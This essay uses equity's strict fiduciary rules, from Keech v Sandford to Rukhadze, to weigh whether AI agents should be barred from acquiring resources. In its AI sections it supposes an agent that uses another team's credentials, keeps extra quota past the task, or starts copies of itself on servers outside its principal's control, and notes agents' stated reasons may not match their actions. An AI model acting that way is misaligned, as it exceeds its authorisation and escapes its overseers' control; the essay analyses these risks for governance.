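# What a strict ban on acquiring resources would cost useful AI agents

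## Equity's strict rules and a ban on acquisition by AI agents

A fiduciary is a person who holds power over someone else's affairs and must use it loyally for them. The oldest example is the trustee, who legally owns property but must manage it for someone else, often a child or a family. Company directors and solicitors are fiduciaries too. The person or organisation a fiduciary acts for is called the principal or, in a trust, the beneficiary. Most of the rules for fiduciaries come from equity, a body of law that developed in the English Court of Chancery alongside the common law. Judges in England, the United States and elsewhere still apply it.

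*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) reports two reasons legal scholars give for treating fiduciaries differently from ordinary parties to a contract. A principal who hands over power becomes vulnerable to its misuse, and no contract can specify in advance everything a trustee or a doctor ought to do. Equity therefore requires fiduciaries to be loyal, and it enforces this duty with rules much stricter than loyalty alone would seem to need.

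### How the rules work

The UK Supreme Court gave the leading recent statement of the English rules in *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025). Under the no-conflict rule, a fiduciary must not enter a position where personal interest and duty may conflict, even if the fiduciary never puts personal interest first. Under the no-profit rule, a fiduciary must hand over any gain made from the position unless the principal gave informed consent.

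The no-profit rule does not cover everything a fiduciary earns. Lord Briggs, who wrote the leading judgment, gave the example of a car company director who bets on horses after work and may keep the winnings. A racing stable director who bet using knowledge from the job would need the company's consent to keep any winnings.

The remedy is an account of profits, which makes the fiduciary hand over the gain whether or not the principal lost anything. If a trustee makes £10,000 by using information that belongs to the trust, and the trust is no worse off, the trustee must hand over the full £10,000, even though an ordinary claim for damages would recover nothing. Good faith is no defence. In a 1942 case about company directors, Lord Russell held that even an "honest and well-intentioned" profiteer must account. Judges can, however, grant an equitable allowance, a share of the profits that the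 fiduciary may keep for work and skill.

A fiduciary is protected if the principal knows the relevant facts and agrees that the fiduciary may keep the profit. Knowing that the fiduciary is making money does not count as agreement. The UK Supreme Court confirmed that a fiduciary who never asked cannot argue that the principal would have said yes.

American trust law has its own rule for conflicted transactions, the no-further-inquiry rule. Suppose a trustee buys a house from the trust at a price that two independent valuers think fair. The beneficiary can still have the sale set aside, and the court will not ask whether it was fair. Only the beneficiary can undo the sale, so they can let it stand if house prices fall and undo it if they rise. In *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, Langbein (2005) argues for relaxing the rule. He quotes an Ohio court that struck down such deals in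 1875 "not because there is fraud, but because there may be fraud". The trustee can avoid the rule if the person who set up the trust authorises the conflict, the beneficiary consents, or a court approves the transaction beforehand.

This strictness rests on a practical judgment that fiduciaries face strong temptation, and that one who controls the property and the records may hide a dishonest deal so well that the beneficiary can never prove it. If courts acted only on proven dishonesty, they would miss much of it. They therefore penalise some honest fiduciaries to deter dishonest ones they could not otherwise catch.

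### Two honest trustees, or nearly so

*Keech v Sandford* (1726) is the usual starting point. A trustee held a lease of a market's profits in trust for a child. Before the lease ran out, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused because the lease covered only profits, which left no goods to seize if the rent went unpaid, and a child could not make a binding promise to pay. The trustee then took the new lease for himself.

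Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, did not accuse the trustee of fraud. He conceded that it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he thought that if trustees could take leases that landlords had refused to renew for beneficiaries, few would be renewed for beneficiaries. His order, which appears in Casemine's *Keech v. Sandford*, required the trustee to assign the lease to the child and account for the profits since the renewal. In return, the trustee received an indemnity against the obligations in the lease.

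In *Keech*, the child at least ended up with something the trustee had taken. *Boardman v Phipps* (decided by the House of Lords in November 1966 and cited by its 1967 report) is harder to accept, because the fiduciaries there had made the trust richer.

Charles Phipps died in 1944 and left his estate in trust for his family. It included 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in Lester & Harris, a textile company with valuable assets and poor profits. By 1956 the trustees were his widow, who was in her eighties and had dementia, his daughter, and an accountant named Wilfred Fox. Thomas Boardman was the trust's solicitor. In December he and Tom Phipps, one of Charles's sons and a beneficiary, attended the company's annual meeting on behalf of the trust and found the board hostile. They concluded that someone friendly to the trust had to take control of the company.

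The will did not allow the trustees to buy more of these shares, the trust had no spare money, and Fox would not consider a purchase in any case. So the two men bid with their own money and at their own risk. The House of Lords' *Phipps v Boardman* (1966) records Fox's testimony that he was "only too glad".

But they relied partly on their connection to the trust. In the Court of Appeal's decision in *Phipps v Boardman* (1965), Lord Denning described how Boardman used his position as the trust's solicitor to get the list of shareholders. The circular the two men sent out drew on what they had heard at the meeting as the trust's representatives. Boardman later told the company's chairman that he was acting for the trust, and obtained detailed trading accounts during their negotiations.

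Hicks sets out the terms of the deal in *Proprietary relief in Boardman v Phipps*. The largest purchase was of 14,567 shares at £4 10s (£4.50) each, and there were also smaller ones. Boardman became chairman and sold off the unprofitable assets. The company then paid its shareholders £3 a share in 1960 and £2 17s 6d (about £2.88) in 1961. That came to £47,000 for the trust's 8,000 shares. Boardman and Tom Phipps made about £75,000 on theirs.

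John Phipps, Tom's brother, sued for five-eighteenths of their profit, which was his share of the estate under the will. He did not allege bad faith. He won at trial, unanimously in the Court of Appeal, and by three votes to two in the House of Lords. Fox was glad, but that did not amount to the trust's consent, since nobody had consulted the widow, who was still a trustee, and the two men had not told the other beneficiaries of their plan when they made it. The courts still allowed the two men generous payment for their work.

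The Lords disagreed about how real the conflict had been. Members of the majority thought the trustees might have wanted their solicitor's advice on whether to try to buy the shares, by which time he was buying them himself. Lord Upjohn, dissenting, thought no reasonable person would have seen a real possibility of this, because a purchase by the trust was out of the question. The trust had put up no money and had gained £47,000. The decision is therefore the standard example of how a strict rule can cost an honest fiduciary money. The rule may also hurt future beneficiaries, if the next solicitor in Boardman's position decides to leave a badly run company alone.

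### From trustees to AI agents

The judges in these cases were writing about people, so any application to software is an inference. An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps with tools, such as a web browser or a payment service, to reach a goal set by its principal. It is not a fiduciary in law. Benthall and Shekman place fiduciary duties on the person or company that operates the system, and they say it is unsettled how those duties apply to computer systems.

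The two cases are alike because both involve delegation. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers a user who asks an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Kolt asks whether the agent may use any website it likes, and when it has to come back for consent. The instruction doesn't settle either question. This is also a long-horizon task, meaning one that takes many dependent steps over hours, days or longer, and it is hard to see how the agent could finish it without acquiring a seller's account, stock, advertising and probably more computing power.

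Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals, good or bad, would find the same means useful, such as resources and staying in operation. If that is right, an observer cannot tell much about an agent's purpose from seeing it gather money or access. This is a reason to consider an acquisition ban, a rule that forbids an AI agent to obtain resources or positions of influence, whatever its reason.

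A ban on acquisition by AI agents is wider than any rule in equity. The trustee in *Keech* was free to seek the lease for the child and did wrong only when he took it for himself, whereas the ban would prevent an agent from doing either.

A ban on acquisition could be applied in three places, one of which is training. AI companies already write down how they want their models to behave and train them accordingly. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is one such document, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes another, which has a section headed "No other objectives". Versions of the Model Spec have ruled out accumulating computing power, data or credentials as an aim of the model's own. That is narrower than a ban on acquisition, because it doesn't cover an agent that gets more storage to finish a user's job. A ban trained into a model applies wherever the model is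 used, but training produces only a tendency, and the developer has to test how reliably the model follows it.

Permissions in the software around the agent can also enforce a ban. The operator who deploys the agent decides which accounts it can open, which servers it can start and whether it has a payment card, and can change these limits from one job to the next. The limits hold regardless of what the model has learned, but they fail if someone configures them badly or the agent finds a password left exposed.

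The remaining option is to put the ban in law. A legislature could forbid companies to run agents that acquire resources, or hold an operator liable for whatever its agent obtained. Such a law would bind people and companies, and much of its effect would come after the event, through fear of liability.

A strict ban on acquiring resources covers two kinds of conduct that most people would want to treat differently. The first is acquiring task resources, which an agent obtains because its assigned task needs them and holds only for that task. For example, if a company sets an agent to reprocess ten years of sales records, the agent might reach its computing quota halfway through. It requests more capacity and explains what it is for, an administrator approves the request, and the extra quota expires when the job ends.

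If the agent finds another team's login details and runs the rest of the job on that team's account, it has taken an illicit position. This means control over money, computing power, access or people that the principal did not authorise, or that outlasts or exceeds the task. The finished records may be identical to those produced after an approved request for more quota, and the agent may have aimed only to finish the job. An agent whose request was approved also takes an illicit position if it arranges to keep the extra quota after the job is done.

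### Rules that cover too much and too little

Any simple rule fits its purpose imperfectly. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is meant to prevent dangerous driving, but it also forbids driving at 35 on an empty, dry road and permits driving at 29 in thick fog. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive where it covers harmless cases and under-inclusive where it misses harmful ones, and the same rule is often both. Overbreadth is the extent to which a rule forbids harmless or useful conduct along with the harmful conduct it targets.

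Langbein argues that the strict rule on fiduciaries deters too much, because it penalises trustees who did the beneficiary no harm or even some good, which discourages other trustees from acting the same way. It also deters too little. If the only penalty is to give the gain back, a dishonest trustee who stands to gain an amount *G*, with a probability *p* of being caught, can expect to keep (1 − *p*) × *G* on average, which is more than nothing unless detection is certain. With one chance in four of being caught, a £100,000 fraud is worth £75,000 in expectation. Handing back the profit is therefore not enough by itself to make fraud unprofitable on average, though damages, legal costs and a ruined reputation also reduce the expected gain.

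An acquisition ban for AI agents would be both too broad and too narrow. It would forbid the approved quota request, but it would not stop an agent from deleting or leaking a customer database using only access that its principal freely gave. The excess breadth matters more when honest work often requires what the rule forbids, and this seems to be more of a problem for agents than for trustees. A trustee can usually manage a trust well without making a private profit from it, while an agent on a long task may be unable to get far without acquiring something.

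Is a broad acquisition ban worth the useful work it would prevent? If not, where could a line between task resources and illicit positions lie?

There are four competing answers to these questions. Supporters of a strict ban would forbid all acquisition because they think illicit positions are hard to detect and preventing them justifies losing some useful work. A second group would judge each acquisition on its merits and let it stand if it could be shown to have served the principal. A third would let agents acquire what a task needs, as long as all of it belongs to the principal. A fourth would have the principal set budgets, permissions and time limits beforehand, let the agent act freely within them, and require it to ask for anything more.

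## The case for a strict ban

English judges have accepted since *Keech v Sandford* that a strict rule will cost some honest people money. They and the scholars who defend them argue mostly that a principal can find out little about someone who knows and controls more.

### Breaches the principal cannot see

Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, starts from the agency problem, which arises when a principal hires someone to make decisions that affect the principal's welfare and that the principal cannot fully observe. Sitkoff finds none of the obvious remedies good enough. Nobody can write instructions for every contingency. A principal who hires an expert because they lack the expertise themselves is badly placed to supervise the work. Results are a poor guide, because a house may fail to sell because the estate agent was lazy or because the market fell. Commission helps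 only partly, since an estate agent on 5% will not put in $100 of extra effort to raise the price by $1,000 when the agent's share of the increase is only $50.

That leaves liability after the event, which depends on someone discovering the breach. *Trusting Trustees* (Leslie, 2005) describes *In re Anneke*, a 1949 Minnesota case in which discovery took about twenty years. A trust company was trustee of a fund that a man had set up for his daughter. The company bought bonds at slightly below face value and sold them to the trust at face value. It sent the father a report on the investments twice a year, and his representative approved many of the purchases.

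The beneficiaries did not object until 1948, about twenty-two years after the trust began. The company had never made clear that the corporation selling the bonds, which had a different name, was its own affiliate. The court therefore refused to treat the father's approval as consent, and the company had to cover the investment losses.

Even after a principal discovers a deal, the fiduciary usually holds most of the evidence about it. *Causation and the fiduciary ‘No Profit’ rule* (Wilde, 2025) explains that the English Court of Appeal relied on this in *Murad v Al-Saraj* (2005). The court would not let a fiduciary keep part of a profit by proving that the principal would have agreed to that part, because what would have happened often depends on matters that only the fiduciary knows. The fiduciary also had to prove that any particular receipt was not part of the improper profit.

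### What a low chance of detection does to the penalty

Robert Cooter and Bradley Freedman gave the standard economic account of these rules in *The Fiduciary Relationship* (1991). They saw the duty of loyalty as an attempt to make it in a fiduciary's own interest to serve the beneficiary. But proof of disloyalty is rare. In a passage that Leslie quotes, they write that "to overcome difficulties in proof, the law infers disloyalty from its appearance". The law presumes that a fiduciary will take the principal's asset whenever doing so is profitable. A court that finds a trustee on both sides of a sale therefore doesn't need to work out what the trustee was thinking.

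Handing back the gain is not enough to deter a fraud that will probably go unproven, so the total penalty *S* has to be larger. If the gain is *G* and the beneficiary has a probability *p* of discovering and proving the breach, the fiduciary's expected return is *G* − *pS*, and the fraud stops paying only when *S* is at least *G*/*p*. For a £100,000 fraud with a one in four chance of being caught, *S* has to be £400,000, made up of the £100,000 gain and another £300,000. If *p* is one in twenty, *S* has to be £2 million, which many individual trustees could not pay. American law allows punitive damages for especially bad breaches, and Sitkoff sees these as a step towards a sufficient penalty for fiduciaries who count on secrecy.

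The other way to deter fraud is to raise *p*, which is the product of *d*, the chance that the beneficiary discovers the transaction, and *q*, the chance of proving it disloyal once discovered. If each is one half, *p* is one quarter. A rule that makes the fiduciary's reasons irrelevant brings *q* close to one. This raises *p* to about one half and cuts the penalty needed from four times the gain to about twice. But honest fiduciaries lose the chance to explain themselves, and the rule does not raise *d*, so undiscovered deals still go unpunished.

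An account of profits also gives fiduciaries a reason to disclose opportunities. A trustee who only had to compensate for losses would have no financial reason to mention a chance to make £10,000 at no cost to the trust. Sitkoff argues that because the whole gain belongs to the principal unless they agree otherwise, the fiduciary has an incentive to disclose the opportunity and negotiate for a share. By the arithmetic above, disclosure pays more than concealment only if the agreed share is larger than 1 − *p*, so this incentive also weakens as detection becomes less likely.

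### *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners*

The UK Supreme Court had a chance to soften the English rule in 2025. The dispute went back to 2008, when a wealthy Georgian businessman died. His family wanted to recover assets from "disorganised and hidden locations" (Lloyd's Law Reporter, *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd*, 2025), and Salford Capital Partners began the work without a settled contract. Irakli Rukhadze, Igor Alexeev and Benjamin Marson held senior fiduciary positions on the recovery side.

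The three men fell out with the business while it was negotiating with the family. According to Wilde, they prepared in bad faith to take the work for themselves and disparaged the business to the family. They then resigned and made their own contract with the family, using confidential information from their old positions. Blackstone Chambers' *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025) puts their profits at around $170 million. The trial judge let them keep 25% as an equitable allowance. Wilde says they had to pay $134 million, which would imply profits of about $179 million.

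On appeal the men asked for a "but for" test, under which a fiduciary would owe only the profits that depended on the breach. They said they could have resigned before doing anything disloyal and won the same contract, and therefore owed nothing. If that failed, they asked to keep half of the profits. The trial judge had found that, without any breach, the two sides would most likely have agreed to split the profits equally.

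To accept this, the court would have had to depart from *Boardman v Phipps* and from the House of Lords' 1942 decision in *Regal (Hastings) Ltd v Gulliver*. In *Regal*, a cinema company wanted a subsidiary to lease two more cinemas but could not afford all the share capital the landlord required. Several directors bought the remaining shares with their own money and later sold them at a profit. They had to pay that profit to the company, despite their good faith and the company's lack of money. By then the company had new owners, who in effect got back part of the price they had just paid for it.

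All seven justices dismissed the appeal. Lord Briggs, with whom three others agreed, held that the profits belong to the principal from the moment the fiduciary makes them. The fiduciary has a duty to reveal them and pay them over, whether or not anyone sues. The duty is meant to deter people from giving in to temptation. Lord Briggs thought it does so because payment is inevitable, and that arguments about what else might have happened would weaken the deterrent. He quoted a judge in *Parker v McKenna* (1874) who, according to LawTeacher's *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd*, wanted to spare principals "the danger of such an inquiry". If the result is too harsh, the court can grant an equitable allowance.

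The other three justices reached the same result by different routes, which the UK Supreme Court summarises:

- Lord Leggatt thought the real rule was that fiduciaries must not use the principal's property, information or opportunities for themselves. In his view a "but for" test was already part of the law, and the three men failed it, since they would have made none of the money without their breaches.
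- Lord Burrows treated the account of profits as a remedy for a wrong. He saw good reasons of principle and policy for ignoring profits that the men might have made lawfully.
- Lady Rose pointed out that Parliament had put the rules for company directors into the Companies Act 2006. She thought any change with such wide effects was a matter for the legislature.

*Rukhadze* is strong authority for the rule but a weak test of how it treats honest people, because the defendants had behaved badly. *Accounting for Profits* (2025), a Cambridge case note, makes this point. A more sympathetic case would involve honest fiduciaries who put up their own money and earned their principals profits that nobody could have made otherwise. Even then, the note doubts that the court would overrule *Regal* or *Boardman*. It also questions Lord Briggs's suggestion that uncertainty about the equitable allowance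 is useful because it adds to the deterrent.

Wilde's more basic complaint is that the court treated two different defences as one. In the first, the fiduciary argues that they could have made the profit lawfully. In the second, the fiduciary proves that they would have made the same profit without the breach. Wilde thinks the court should have considered the second defence separately. If a fiduciary can prove it, the difficulty of proof is a weaker reason for refusing to hear it, and the refusal then has to be justified by the effect on other fiduciaries.

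### When the fiduciary is sincere

Samet (2008) argues that honest fiduciaries are themselves a reason for strictness, because people deceive themselves about their motives. The arguments so far treat harm to honest fiduciaries only as a side effect of the rule. A trustee who wants to buy a cottage from the trust might sincerely conclude that prices are about to fall and that a quick sale suits everyone. Samet holds that fiduciaries are especially prone to this because their duties leave wide room for judgment and their power over the principal adds to the temptation. The remedy is to keep them from considering whether a particular conflict is acceptable, since that is when they deceive themselves.

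If Samet is right, good faith is poor evidence that a deal was fair, and a court gains less than one might expect from asking about it. The rule is only a partial remedy, because a trustee still has to recognise that a deal falls under it, and self-deception can affect that judgment too.

Another argument for strictness applies whatever the trustee's motives. *Liberty in Loyalty* (Criddle, 2017) draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which defines liberty as freedom from domination. On this view, a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with their affairs at will, even if the other person is kind and never does so. If a trustee may take profits whenever the trustee thinks it fair, the beneficiary depends on the trustee's goodwill. Criddle argues that the duty of loyalty exists mainly to prevent this dependence, and that scholars should abandon the usual explanation,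 that it deters opportunism.

Criddle sees that as a reason not to relax the no-conflict and no-profit rules. It also weakens the honest fiduciary's complaint, since being honest doesn't limit a person's power. But informed consent gives the principal a check on that power, so the argument is stronger against gains made without permission than against gains in general.

### Why Leslie would keep the strict rule for trustees

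Langbein would let a trustee defend a conflicted transaction by proving that it was in the beneficiary's best interest. Leslie opposes this, partly because of the beneficiary's weak position. Shareholders who distrust a company's directors can sell their shares, and the share price gives some warning of trouble. Trust beneficiaries are often minors or people without financial experience. Many depend on the income, and they cannot sell their interest in the trust.

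Leslie also thinks a flat rule, unlike a fairness test, makes it clear to every trustee before any dispute that they must not do business with the trust. Under a fairness test, a trustee considering such a deal would start working out how to defend it. Leslie worries that this would weaken the moral norm behind the law, and that trustees would then test the limits even in cases that never reach a court.

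Sitkoff explains that in fiduciary law, courts use specific rules for recurring situations and keep broad duties of loyalty and care behind them. The rules make decisions easier and more predictable, and the broad duties apply to fiduciaries who find a way around the rules. A strict rule on acquiring resources would need similar broad duties behind it.

Leslie finds the objection that strictness discourages useful deals unpersuasive, because a trustee with a good deal in mind can ask the beneficiaries or a court for approval first. Leslie argues that Langbein has not shown that the rule deters too much "to any significant degree". Leslie expects that a fairness test would increase opportunism, "at least at the margins", but this too is a prediction from incentives and norms. Leslie would still enforce narrow waivers for particular transactions if the person who set up the trust understood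 them.

### The parallel case for AI agents

AI agents most resemble fiduciaries in how hard it is to prove why they acquired something. An agent on a long-horizon task may take thousands of steps, more than anyone will read. If it starts a second server, the log entry may look the same whether the task needs the server or the agent will keep it running afterwards. Instrumental convergence makes the two cases harder to tell apart, because extra resources help with most goals.

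A reviewer can ask the agent for its reasons, but the answer is more text from the same model and may not match the process that produced the action. The reviewer is in much the same position as the father in *Anneke*, who received regular reports that left out the fact he needed. Cooter and Freedman's reasoning, applied to agents, implies that the principal should treat the acquisition itself as the breach, without trying to establish its purpose.

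Samet's argument applies less directly to models, because it concerns human psychology and it is unclear whether a model can deceive itself, but a simpler version of the worry may be enough. Suppose an agent is allowed to acquire whatever its task needs, and it can finish a job in two hours on its existing quota or in twenty minutes with three more servers. If training rewarded it for finishing quickly, it may have learned to count the servers as necessary. Under a flat ban, the agent does not decide whether extra resources are necessary.

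The ban would also be easy to monitor. If an agent is not allowed to make payments, any payment is a violation, and software can flag it without assessing its purpose. In the earlier notation, this brings *q* close to one. Software that records every payment can also raise *d*, which equity's strict rules do not do by themselves.

How strict the rule should be may depend on how independently the agent works. In *Distinguishing Trustees and Protecting Beneficiaries*, Boxx quotes the trust scholar Austin Scott's principle that a fiduciary's duty grows with their independent authority. A trustee therefore has a stricter duty of loyalty than someone with limited powers. By the same reasoning, an agent that works unsupervised for a week would face tighter rules than one that checks in at every step, even though the week-long job probably needs more resources.

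The analogy is weaker on remedies, where the supporter of a ban has to go further than equity does. Sitkoff describes a system in which fiduciaries act freely and the principal scrutinises their conduct afterwards. He rejects taking away their power instead, because that would also prevent them from doing useful things for the principal. His objection applies directly to an acquisition ban, which takes away power in advance.

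The best reply is that scrutiny afterwards works only if someone can still undo the damage. The trustee in *Keech* could assign the lease, and the defendants in *Rukhadze* could pay. But a court order may not be able to recover what an agent gains by copying passwords or starting copies of itself on servers outside the principal's control. Until someone finds and shuts down those copies, the principal depends on them to behave well, which is the kind of dependence Criddle objects to in a trust.

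In a hypothetical case, the average acquisition saves the principal $50, but one in a million causes an irrecoverable loss of $100 million. The expected loss is then $100 per acquisition, so the ban is worth having. If the chance is one in ten million, the expected loss is $10 and the ban costs more than it saves. The case for a ban can therefore be strong even if serious harm is very rare, but it depends heavily on a probability that is hard to estimate. It also assumes that no narrower rule would prevent the same losses.

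Equity's strict rules let a fiduciary ask for consent, which a complete ban would not allow. Leslie's defence of strictness relies on that option. A supporter of the ban could reply that consent is unreliable when the information behind it is poor, and that the agent would supply most of that information. The father's representative in *Anneke* approved purchases for years without knowing who was selling. An administrator who handles fifty requests a day might do no better. But this problem supports checking the agent's claims independently as much as it supports refusing every request.

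### Does a rule against temptation make sense for an AI agent?

Lord Briggs justified the no-profit rule by pointing to human temptation. An AI agent does not spend money on itself, and making it hand over a profit may have no effect on what it does next. If the agent has no self-interest to deter, equity's main reason for penalising honest fiduciaries seems to disappear.

The objection holds against a ban that works by threatening the agent, but it is weaker against one that developers train into a model or operators enforce through permissions. For example, an agent without a payment card cannot buy anything, whatever its motives. Training and permissions prevent acquisition without relying on the agent to fear a penalty.

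The underlying problem arises whenever an agent pursues something other than what the principal wants and the principal cannot easily see the difference, even if the agent is not selfish. When an agent finishes its job on another team's account, that team loses computing time and the principal has to answer for the unauthorised access, whatever the agent was trying to do.

Some lawyers doubt that deterrence explains the human rule. In *Rukhadze*, Stevens (2025) asks what Lord Briggs would think the rule should be if someone proved that it had no effect on how fiduciaries behave. Stevens thinks fiduciaries must hand over the profit because loyalty requires it. That reasoning applies even if the fiduciary is not selfish, but it supports only giving the principal whatever an agent obtains, not stopping the agent from obtaining it. Criddle's argument is more useful to a supporter of the ban,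 because domination depends on what the agent could do with its resources, not on what it wants.

An operator that earns more when its agent finishes sooner has little reason to ask where the agent got extra servers. A legal ban with a large enough penalty would give the operator an incentive to find out.

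## The case for judging each acquisition on its merits

Langbein accepts that trustees must be loyal, but he objects to how American law enforces loyalty. A court will undo a transaction in which the trustee had a conflict of interest, even if it left the beneficiary better off. He would have the court uphold the transaction if the trustee proves that it was a prudent way to serve the beneficiary. A similar rule for AI agents would let an acquisition stand if someone could show that the task needed it.

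### Why the strict rule may be out of date

Langbein disagrees with the claim, which he quotes from Bogert's treatise on trusts, that nobody can act fairly in the same transaction for both himself and a beneficiary. He thinks people do it every day. For example, a dentist who finds a decayed tooth also sells the patient a thousand-dollar crown. Requiring a second dentist to do the work would remove the conflict and prevent some unnecessary crowns, but every patient would have to pay for two examinations. So the law lets one dentist do both and punishes those who abuse the conflict.

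In 1992, undercover investigators in California and New Jersey found evidence that Sears car repair shops were selling customers repairs they didn't need, and Sears set aside $27 million to settle the claims. Langbein thinks separating diagnosis from repair would still cost customers more than it saved them.

Trusts contain many similar conflicts. A man may leave property in trust to support his widow for life, with what is left going to their children, and name one of the children as trustee. That child inherits more by paying the mother less. Fees also create a conflict, since every dollar a trustee charges comes out of the trust. For this reason, English law traditionally made trustees serve without pay. American law allows reasonable pay, and beneficiaries get professional management in return.

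Langbein would keep a flat ban on some conflicts of interest, such as an athlete betting on their own team's performance or a lawyer representing both sides in a lawsuit, because the temptation is strong and misconduct is hard to detect. His disagreement with defenders of the strict rule is therefore partly about facts, especially how well a court can find out what a trustee did.

The English Court of Chancery settled the strict rule in the early nineteenth century, when it was very bad at establishing facts. Witnesses answered written questions that lawyers had drafted in advance, and nobody could question a witness twice or cross-examine one in front of a judge. Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, conceded in 1803 that in most such cases "no Court is equal to the examination and ascertainment of the truth". A rule that avoided inquiring into the facts made sense in that court. Langbein calls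 the rule "Bleak House law", after Dickens's novel about an endless Chancery suit.

Courts today hear live witnesses and can make each side hand over documents. Trustees have to keep clear accounts, and a court will resolve doubts against a trustee who didn't. In the 1950s an American trustee could usually wait for a beneficiary to ask for information, but the Uniform Trust Code of 2000, a model statute for the states, requires trustees to volunteer the facts that beneficiaries need to protect themselves.

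Langbein admits that routine records will miss some irregularities and that amateur trustees tend to keep worse records. The trust company in *Anneke* sent regular reports but left out the fact that mattered. A duty to report therefore doesn't help much unless someone can check the reports against another source.

### The auction rule, *Kilmer* and *Gleeson*

Suppose a trustee has to sell a Monet to pay the trust's taxes and puts it up for auction. The trustee cannot safely bid on it, because the beneficiary can claim any profit if the trustee wins and later resells the painting, or demand the painting back if the trustee keeps it.

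The beneficiary may lose from this too. Suppose the trustee would pay up to $11 million for a painting, and the two highest outside bidders would stop at $10 million and $9 million. The painting sells for just over $10 million if the trustee bids and just over $9 million otherwise, so the rule costs the beneficiary about $1 million.

Scott's treatise on trusts defends the rule by arguing that a trustee who hopes to buy cheaply might discourage other bidders. Langbein finds it absurd that one trustee could do this to the world's museums and dealers. He takes the danger more seriously at a sale of farmland, where an executor who plans to bid has little reason to search the county for rival bidders. In both cases, he would let the trustee prove that the sale was properly run.

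*In re Kilmer's Will*, a New York case from 1946, concerned executors who had to sell a commercial property to pay estate taxes. An investor named Cohen offered more than the appraised value. One executor, Ely, thought the Woolworth company might pay even more and asked the others to turn Cohen down. They agreed on the condition that Ely buy the property himself at Cohen's price if Woolworth declined and Cohen did not renew his offer. Both happened, and Ely had to buy the property.

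Some years later, several beneficiaries asked the court to undo the sale, presumably because the property had risen in value. The judge had "no doubt" that the executors had acted without ulterior motives, and he found the price fair. He set the sale aside anyway, so that less honest executors could not copy it. Ely lost the property and any gain on it. He would also have borne the loss if its value had fallen, so the estate had received a free guarantee against a fall in value.

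*In re Will of Gleeson* arose from a farm tenancy. Mary Gleeson died on 14 February 1952, fifteen days before the new planting season, owning 160 acres of farmland in Illinois. Her will made Con Colbrook, who had rented the land from her for the previous two years, both executor and trustee. He renewed the lease to himself for the year because, he argued, good tenants are hard to find at short notice. He had told two of the beneficiaries beforehand.

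StudyBuddy Pro's *In re Gleeson* adds that Colbrook and a partner had sown wheat there the previous autumn, and that he raised the cash rent from $6 to $10 an acre. On 160 acres, this gave the trust another $640 a year. The court accepted that he had acted honestly and that the trust had lost nothing, but still awarded the trust his profits from the crop.

Langbein reads *Gleeson* as requiring a trustee to leave land idle rather than rent it himself. That reading is a little too strong, because Colbrook might have found another tenant in time. The wheat also gave him a personal reason to stay, the kind of interest the rule is meant to guard against. Still, he paid more rent than before and lost his year's profit.

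*Kilmer* and *Gleeson*, like *Boardman v Phipps*, are good evidence that the rule sometimes punishes people who helped the beneficiary. They can't show how often it deters trustees, because no lawsuit follows when a trustee decides not to bid or offer a guarantee. So Leslie's objection that nobody has shown serious overdeterrence still has force.

### How well-advised trustees escape the rule

Despite its harshness, the rule lasted two centuries while trusts grew into a large industry. Langbein explains this by saying that "its bark has been worse than its bite". A trustee with a good lawyer has several ways to avoid the rule.

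The person who sets up a trust, called the settlor, can authorise a conflict of interest in the trust document. Courts will also infer permission if the settlor knowingly chose a trustee with a conflict, such as a child who stands to inherit. But most settlors of long-running trusts are dead by the time an unexpected opportunity comes up, so they cannot authorise it.

A beneficiary's consent protects the trustee only if the beneficiary knows their rights and the material facts. If the trustee has an opposing interest, the terms must also be objectively fair. Some newer laws let parents consent for children, including unborn ones.

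A trustee can also ask a court for approval before the transaction. *Davoue v Fanning*, the 1816 New York case that brought the strict rule to America, already allowed this. The judge asks whether the transaction is in the beneficiary's best interest, a question the no-further-inquiry rule bars courts from considering once the deal is done. But the application is public, slow and expensive, and a buyer may not wait for the court to decide.

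Finally, statutes make exceptions for whole classes of transaction. Many states let a bank that serves as trustee deposit trust money with its own commercial branch. They also let banks pool money from many small trusts in one fund, and by 2005 nearly every state let banks invest trust money in mutual funds that they or their affiliates ran. In each case the bank profits, but it must still act in the beneficiary's best interest.

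These exceptions may be the result of lobbying by banks. Langbein, who disclosed that he had advised a large mutual fund organisation, agrees that the industry promoted the mutual fund statutes. But he points out that the US Department of Labor, which he considers less open to the industry's influence, has allowed a similar arrangement for pension plans since 1977. Even so, some banks had to pay significant sums in class actions that accused them of moving trust money into their own funds without due regard for beneficiaries.

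The trustees most likely to suffer under the rule are therefore those who have never heard of the exceptions, typically relatives serving as amateur trustees. Langbein concludes that the exceptions should become the rule. Someone who favours strictness could instead conclude that a strict rule does little harm if it has good exceptions, and that amateurs need better advice. Who is right depends on how often the exceptions are too slow or too expensive to use.

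### The rebuttable presumption

Courts now conclusively presume that a conflicted transaction was disloyal. Langbein would make that presumption rebuttable. The beneficiary would still only have to show the conflict, but the trustee could then defend the transaction by proving that it was "prudently undertaken in the best interest of the beneficiaries". A trustee who failed to prove this would face the same remedies as now.

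The court would ask whether a prudent trustee in the same position would have expected the beneficiary to gain, given what was known at the time. The trustee's sincerity would not be enough to pass this test, and the result would not depend on whether the investment later made or lost money.

Langbein also recognises that a beneficiary might not challenge a trustee who had a possible defence, for fear of losing and having to pay the legal costs. He therefore proposes that the trustee pay the beneficiary's reasonable costs whenever the trustee could prudently have asked a court first. A settlor who prefers the strict rule could write it into the trust.

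In the earlier example, beneficiaries discovered half of all disloyal transactions, and the strict rule cut the penalty needed to deter fraud from four times the gain to about twice. If trustees could instead defend a transaction but had to prove their case, and courts rejected four out of five dishonest defences, the chance of a penalty would be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the penalty would have to be two and a half times the gain. On these invented numbers, courts could hear honest trustees and still keep most of the strict rule's extra deterrence.

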